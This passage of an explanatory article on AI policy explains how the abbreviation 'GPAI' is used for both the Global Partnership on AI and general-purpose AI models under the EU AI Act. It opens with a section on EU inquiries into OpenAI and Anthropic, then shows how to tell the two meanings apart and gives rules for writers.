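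In October, the Commission asked both companies for information about the attacks (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). It followed up in November with questions about the number of incidents, the effects in the EU and the changes the companies had since made to their safety practices (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups asked the EU to build its own capacity to check providers' claims about compute and test results. The AI Office currently relies heavily on what providers declare.

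On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not fined either company.

Any case may depend on the Act's exemption for research. Both incidents happened during testing, and legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies at that stage. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument is easier to make if the models, or versions of them, were already on the EU market, because the definition excludes research models only "before they are placed on the market". For a model that had never been placed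 on the market, the Commission would have to show that the provider's duties begin during development. The duty to notify offers some support for this view, since a provider must report a model as soon as it knows that training will cross the compute threshold.

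## How the shared abbreviation misleads, and how to tell which meaning is intended

Most confusing uses of "GPAI" are correct but ambiguous, so a reader who knows only the other meaning has to work out what the letters stand for. It is an error to credit the Partnership with the EU's work, or vice versa. Only one clear error is known, and context usually shows which meaning the writer intended. Nobody appears to have measured how often people make this mistake.

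### An error in a profile of the Partnership

ActuIA's *GPAI*, a profile of the Partnership on a French AI news site, confuses the two meanings. It correctly describes the 2020 launch by Canada and France, the OECD's role as host and the four working groups. But it later discusses the EU AI Act and claims that the Partnership has stepped up its work to make the companies behind general-purpose AI models follow the new rules. It then presents the Code of Practice as an example of the Partnership's guidance.

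Neither claim is true. The AI Office supervises these providers, and the Partnership has no power over them. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 model providers, academics, rightsholders, civil society groups and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Some of the Partnership's advisers may have commented on the drafts, but that would not make the Code the Partnership's work.

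The Code is an EU document about an EU law, but a reader who believed the profile would attribute it to the Partnership and assume that governments including those of the United States, India and Japan had approved it. A company might also take its questions to the OECD in Paris instead of the AI Office.

The reader could also misjudge the legal force of the rules. They might conclude that the Partnership can enforce the AI Act or, knowing that the Partnership only gives advice, dismiss the Code as more advice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the underlying duties are binding.

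ActuIA also files news about both subjects under one "GPAI" tag, and describes the articles as linked to "this actor", meaning the Partnership. Some of the 2021 and 2022 articles cover the Partnership's summits in Paris and Tokyo. The 2025 articles cover the Code's third draft and final version, and a request by about fifty European companies for a two-year pause in the AI Act.

The tag may explain the error, because a person or program writing the profile from the tagged articles would have found the Code among the Partnership's latest news. One sentence uses the abbreviation in both senses: "GPAI", the organisation, has worked on guidelines for "general-purpose AI models (GPAI)". No comparable mistake is known in an official or scholarly document.

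### Ambiguous cases

The OECD's database of AI policies has entries for both meanings. A national contact point added *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) on 18 May 2026, and an OECD analyst added *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) on 21 July. Anyone who searches the database for "GPAI" has to separate the two subjects, but the full titles make the meaning clear because they spell out the term.

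Both entries contain mistakes that the abbreviation did not cause. The Partnership's entry gives it two centres, leaving out Tokyo, and the Code's entry gives it four chapters instead of three.

The Partnership and general-purpose AI both appear in *Bridging frameworks*, an article by Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter published on the OECD's AI policy site on 30 September 2026. It compares the EU's rules with the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework. The disclaimer at the top calls the Partnership "the GPAI", and a photograph shows the Partnership's fifth Plenary, but the text around the photograph discusses the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The article avoids a clash by shortening the Code's name to "CoP".

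The Hiroshima AI Process is a G7 initiative on advanced AI. Its reporting framework is a voluntary questionnaire in which organisations that develop, supply or use advanced AI systems describe how they manage the risks. Their reports are public so that others can compare them. The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in May 2026, with a shorter process meant to help smaller companies take part.

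In June 2026, CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the new questionnaire with the AI Act and the Code. It found that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those (about 46% of the whole questionnaire) align strongly or partly with the EU requirements. A company that already complies with the EU rules could therefore reuse much of its evidence but would still have a good deal to write.

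Ségerie and Salter's OECD article distinguishes the Hiroshima framework from the Act and the Code by its "being both voluntary and public". The Code is also voluntary, though a quick reader could take this phrase to mean that it is compulsory. It differs from the framework because most of the information it calls for goes to regulators and to companies that build on the models, not to the public.

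The Hiroshima framework could easily cause another mix-up, because the OECD both runs it and hosts the Partnership, and many of the companies it is meant for develop general-purpose AI models. Readers could take a phrase such as "GPAI reporting framework" to mean the Partnership, the EU's rules or the Hiroshima questionnaire.

The EU belongs to the Partnership and also enforces the AI Act, so "the EU's role in GPAI" could refer to its membership or to its regulation of general-purpose AI. "The EU's GPAI obligations" is clearer, since the Partnership imposes no comparable duties on companies, but it could still be read as obligations the EU has as a member.

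Wikipedia redirects "GPAI" to its article on the Partnership, the older meaning, according to Longterm Wiki's saved copy of the page from 20 March 2026. A note at the top directs people looking for general-purpose AI to a section of the article "Foundation model". The redirect is reasonable, but someone following news about the AI Act lands on the wrong subject first.

### The Partnership on AI and the longer abbreviations

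A third organisation, the Partnership on AI (PAI), has a name that is even easier to confuse with that of the Global Partnership on AI, and its abbreviation lacks only the G. PAI is a non-profit coalition that large technology companies founded in 2016, four years before governments launched the Global Partnership. Its members include companies, universities and civil society groups, but not governments.

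It is correct to write that the Partnership on AI (PAI) contributed to the GPAI Code of Practice, but adding "Global" to its name would credit the wrong organisation. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, PAI describes giving written feedback on several drafts, attending plenary sessions and contributing to all four drafting working groups.

Several longer abbreviations refer only to the technology:

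- **GPAIS** usually means general-purpose AI systems. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) uses it for systems that can complete many distinct tasks and have no fixed purpose.
- **GPAIM** means a general-purpose AI model.
- **GPAISR**, or GPAI-SR with a hyphen, adds "systemic risk". A law paper, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), writes "GPAISR models" for those in the Act's systemic-risk tier.

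A final S can also mark a plural. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, uses "General Purpose AIs (GPAIs)" in *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies signed up to Code* (2025). Only the lowercase "s" distinguishes this from GPAIS, so the two look identical in a headline set in capitals.

The AI Act treats models and systems differently, but writers use "GPAI" alone for both. The European Commission writes "General-purpose AI models (GPAI)", where the abbreviation stands for the models. Other writers use it for the whole field, as many did during the negotiations on the Act.

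In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), Barrett, Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, replaced most uses of "GPAIS" from their first edition with "GPAI/foundation models". They wanted to show that their advice was mainly for developers of the underlying models, not for companies building products on them.

### Other languages

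The Partnership's French abbreviation is PMIA, for *Partenariat mondial sur l'intelligence artificielle*. Using it avoids the clash, but French writers do not always use it. ActuIA introduces the Partnership in French as "Partenariat mondial sur l'IA (GPAI)", and one of its headlines about the 2021 summit uses both PMIA and GPAI.

Chinese writers can also use the English letters for the EU category. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article on AI Act enforcement for the business news outlet Yicai, Gao (高, 2026) puts "GPAI" in brackets after the Chinese words for general-purpose AI models, which make the meaning clear. But later Gao uses "GPAI" alone before the Chinese word for "provider", so a reader who starts there has to infer the meaning from that word.

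The ambiguity therefore also occurs outside English, although writers can easily avoid it in a language that has its own words for both meanings. These two examples are too few to show how common the English abbreviation is in either language.

### Four tests for an unexplained "GPAI"

The quickest way to tell which meaning is intended is to find where the writer spells out the abbreviation. Headlines, search results and short extracts often don't spell it out, but four other clues can help.

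| Clue | Suggests the Partnership | Suggests general-purpose AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Before December 2022 | None on its own | Both meanings are in use today |
| Neighbouring words | Members, ministers, Plenary, summit | Model, provider, systemic risk, training compute | "Council", "plenary" and "working group" fit both |
| Issuing body | The Partnership, its secretariat or one of its three centres | The AI Office or a law firm advising AI companies | The OECD and the EU deal with both |
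| Legal force | Recommendations and joint projects | Legal duties, deadlines and fines | The EU also issues non-binding documents |

The date is useful mainly for older texts, since the earliest firm example of "GPAI" meaning general-purpose AI is from December 2022. For later texts, the date is less helpful. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) still uses "GPAI" for the Partnership and suggests that Ukraine could consider joining, though its title and discussion of European rules might lead a reader to expect general-purpose AI.

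The reverse happens in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which uses "GPAI" for the technology throughout, although the paper is about governments and international cooperation. Readers who saw its phrase "global GPAI initiatives" out of context could easily think it meant the Partnership's projects.

The words around "GPAI", especially the noun that follows it, are generally the best guide to its meaning. "GPAI providers", as in the title of Mätzler's article on the AI Office's requests for information, almost certainly means companies that provide general-purpose AI. If GPAI invites countries to join or holds a summit, it is the Partnership.

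Some words that seem to settle which meaning is intended are used with both. The Partnership has a Plenary and has had four working groups, but the people drafting the Code also met in plenary sessions and four working groups. "General-purpose" can mislead too, because the OECD calls AI a "general-purpose digital technology" on a page about the Partnership, referring to AI as a whole rather than the category in the Act.

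Knowing who published a document helps most when the publisher works on only one of the two subjects. *What is GPAI?* describes the Partnership, and its publisher, NICT, is the Japanese institute that hosts the Partnership's Tokyo centre. An EU law firm using the same title would probably be explaining the AI Act.

If a text threatens companies with fines over "GPAI", the term refers to the technology, because the Partnership cannot fine anyone. If the rules are voluntary, the term could have either meaning. It may well still refer to the technology, since Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions they mapped across twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, were in binding law.

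Three common phrases show how the clues work together.

**"GPAI guidelines"** usually means the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025. Clifford Chance calls them the "GPAI Guidelines" and gives similar short names to the Code and the Commission's template for summaries of training content. Both the guidelines and the Partnership's advice are non-binding, so legal force doesn't help tell them apart. If the text using the phrase is older than July 2025, its date can rule out the final guidelines.

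"GPAI guidelines" could still refer to the Partnership in a text about several international bodies. The 2025 survey *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* has a heading on the Partnership's "(GPAI) Principles" and turns next to UNESCO's ethics recommendation. There, "GPAI guidelines" would more naturally mean advice from the Partnership. The surrounding headings are a better guide to the meaning than the phrase itself.

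"GPAI Council" usually means the Partnership's meeting of ministers. But the Council of the EU helped write the AI Act, and a report on "the Council's GPAI position" would be about that law. When Creative Commons put "European Council" and "GPAI" in one headline in December 2022, it meant an EU institution and general-purpose AI. Readers can tell which meaning is intended by checking whether the Council is directing the Partnership's work or amending legislation.

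**"GPAI code"** nearly always means the EU's Code of Practice, which the European Commission calls the "GPAI code of practice". Readers might still connect it with the Partnership because the Code is voluntary, outside experts wrote it, and its signatories have formed a Signatory Taskforce. The AI Office chairs the taskforce, which is meant to help signatories apply the Code consistently and is not one of the Partnership's expert groups.

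### Rules for writers

Writers can prevent most of these problems with a few small changes:

- Spell out the term at its first use, including in summaries that people may read separately from the main text.
- Use "GPAI" for only one of the two meanings in any document. If both subjects come up, "the Partnership" and "general-purpose AI" are clear and not much longer.
- Put "EU" before the names of the Code and the guidelines. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) does this in its title.
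- Write "model", "system" or "provider" after the abbreviation when the difference affects who has a legal duty.
- Give the Partnership on AI its full name at first mention, and explain that it is a separate non-profit.
- Use separate tags for the two meanings on websites and in databases, and check older articles before reusing a tag.
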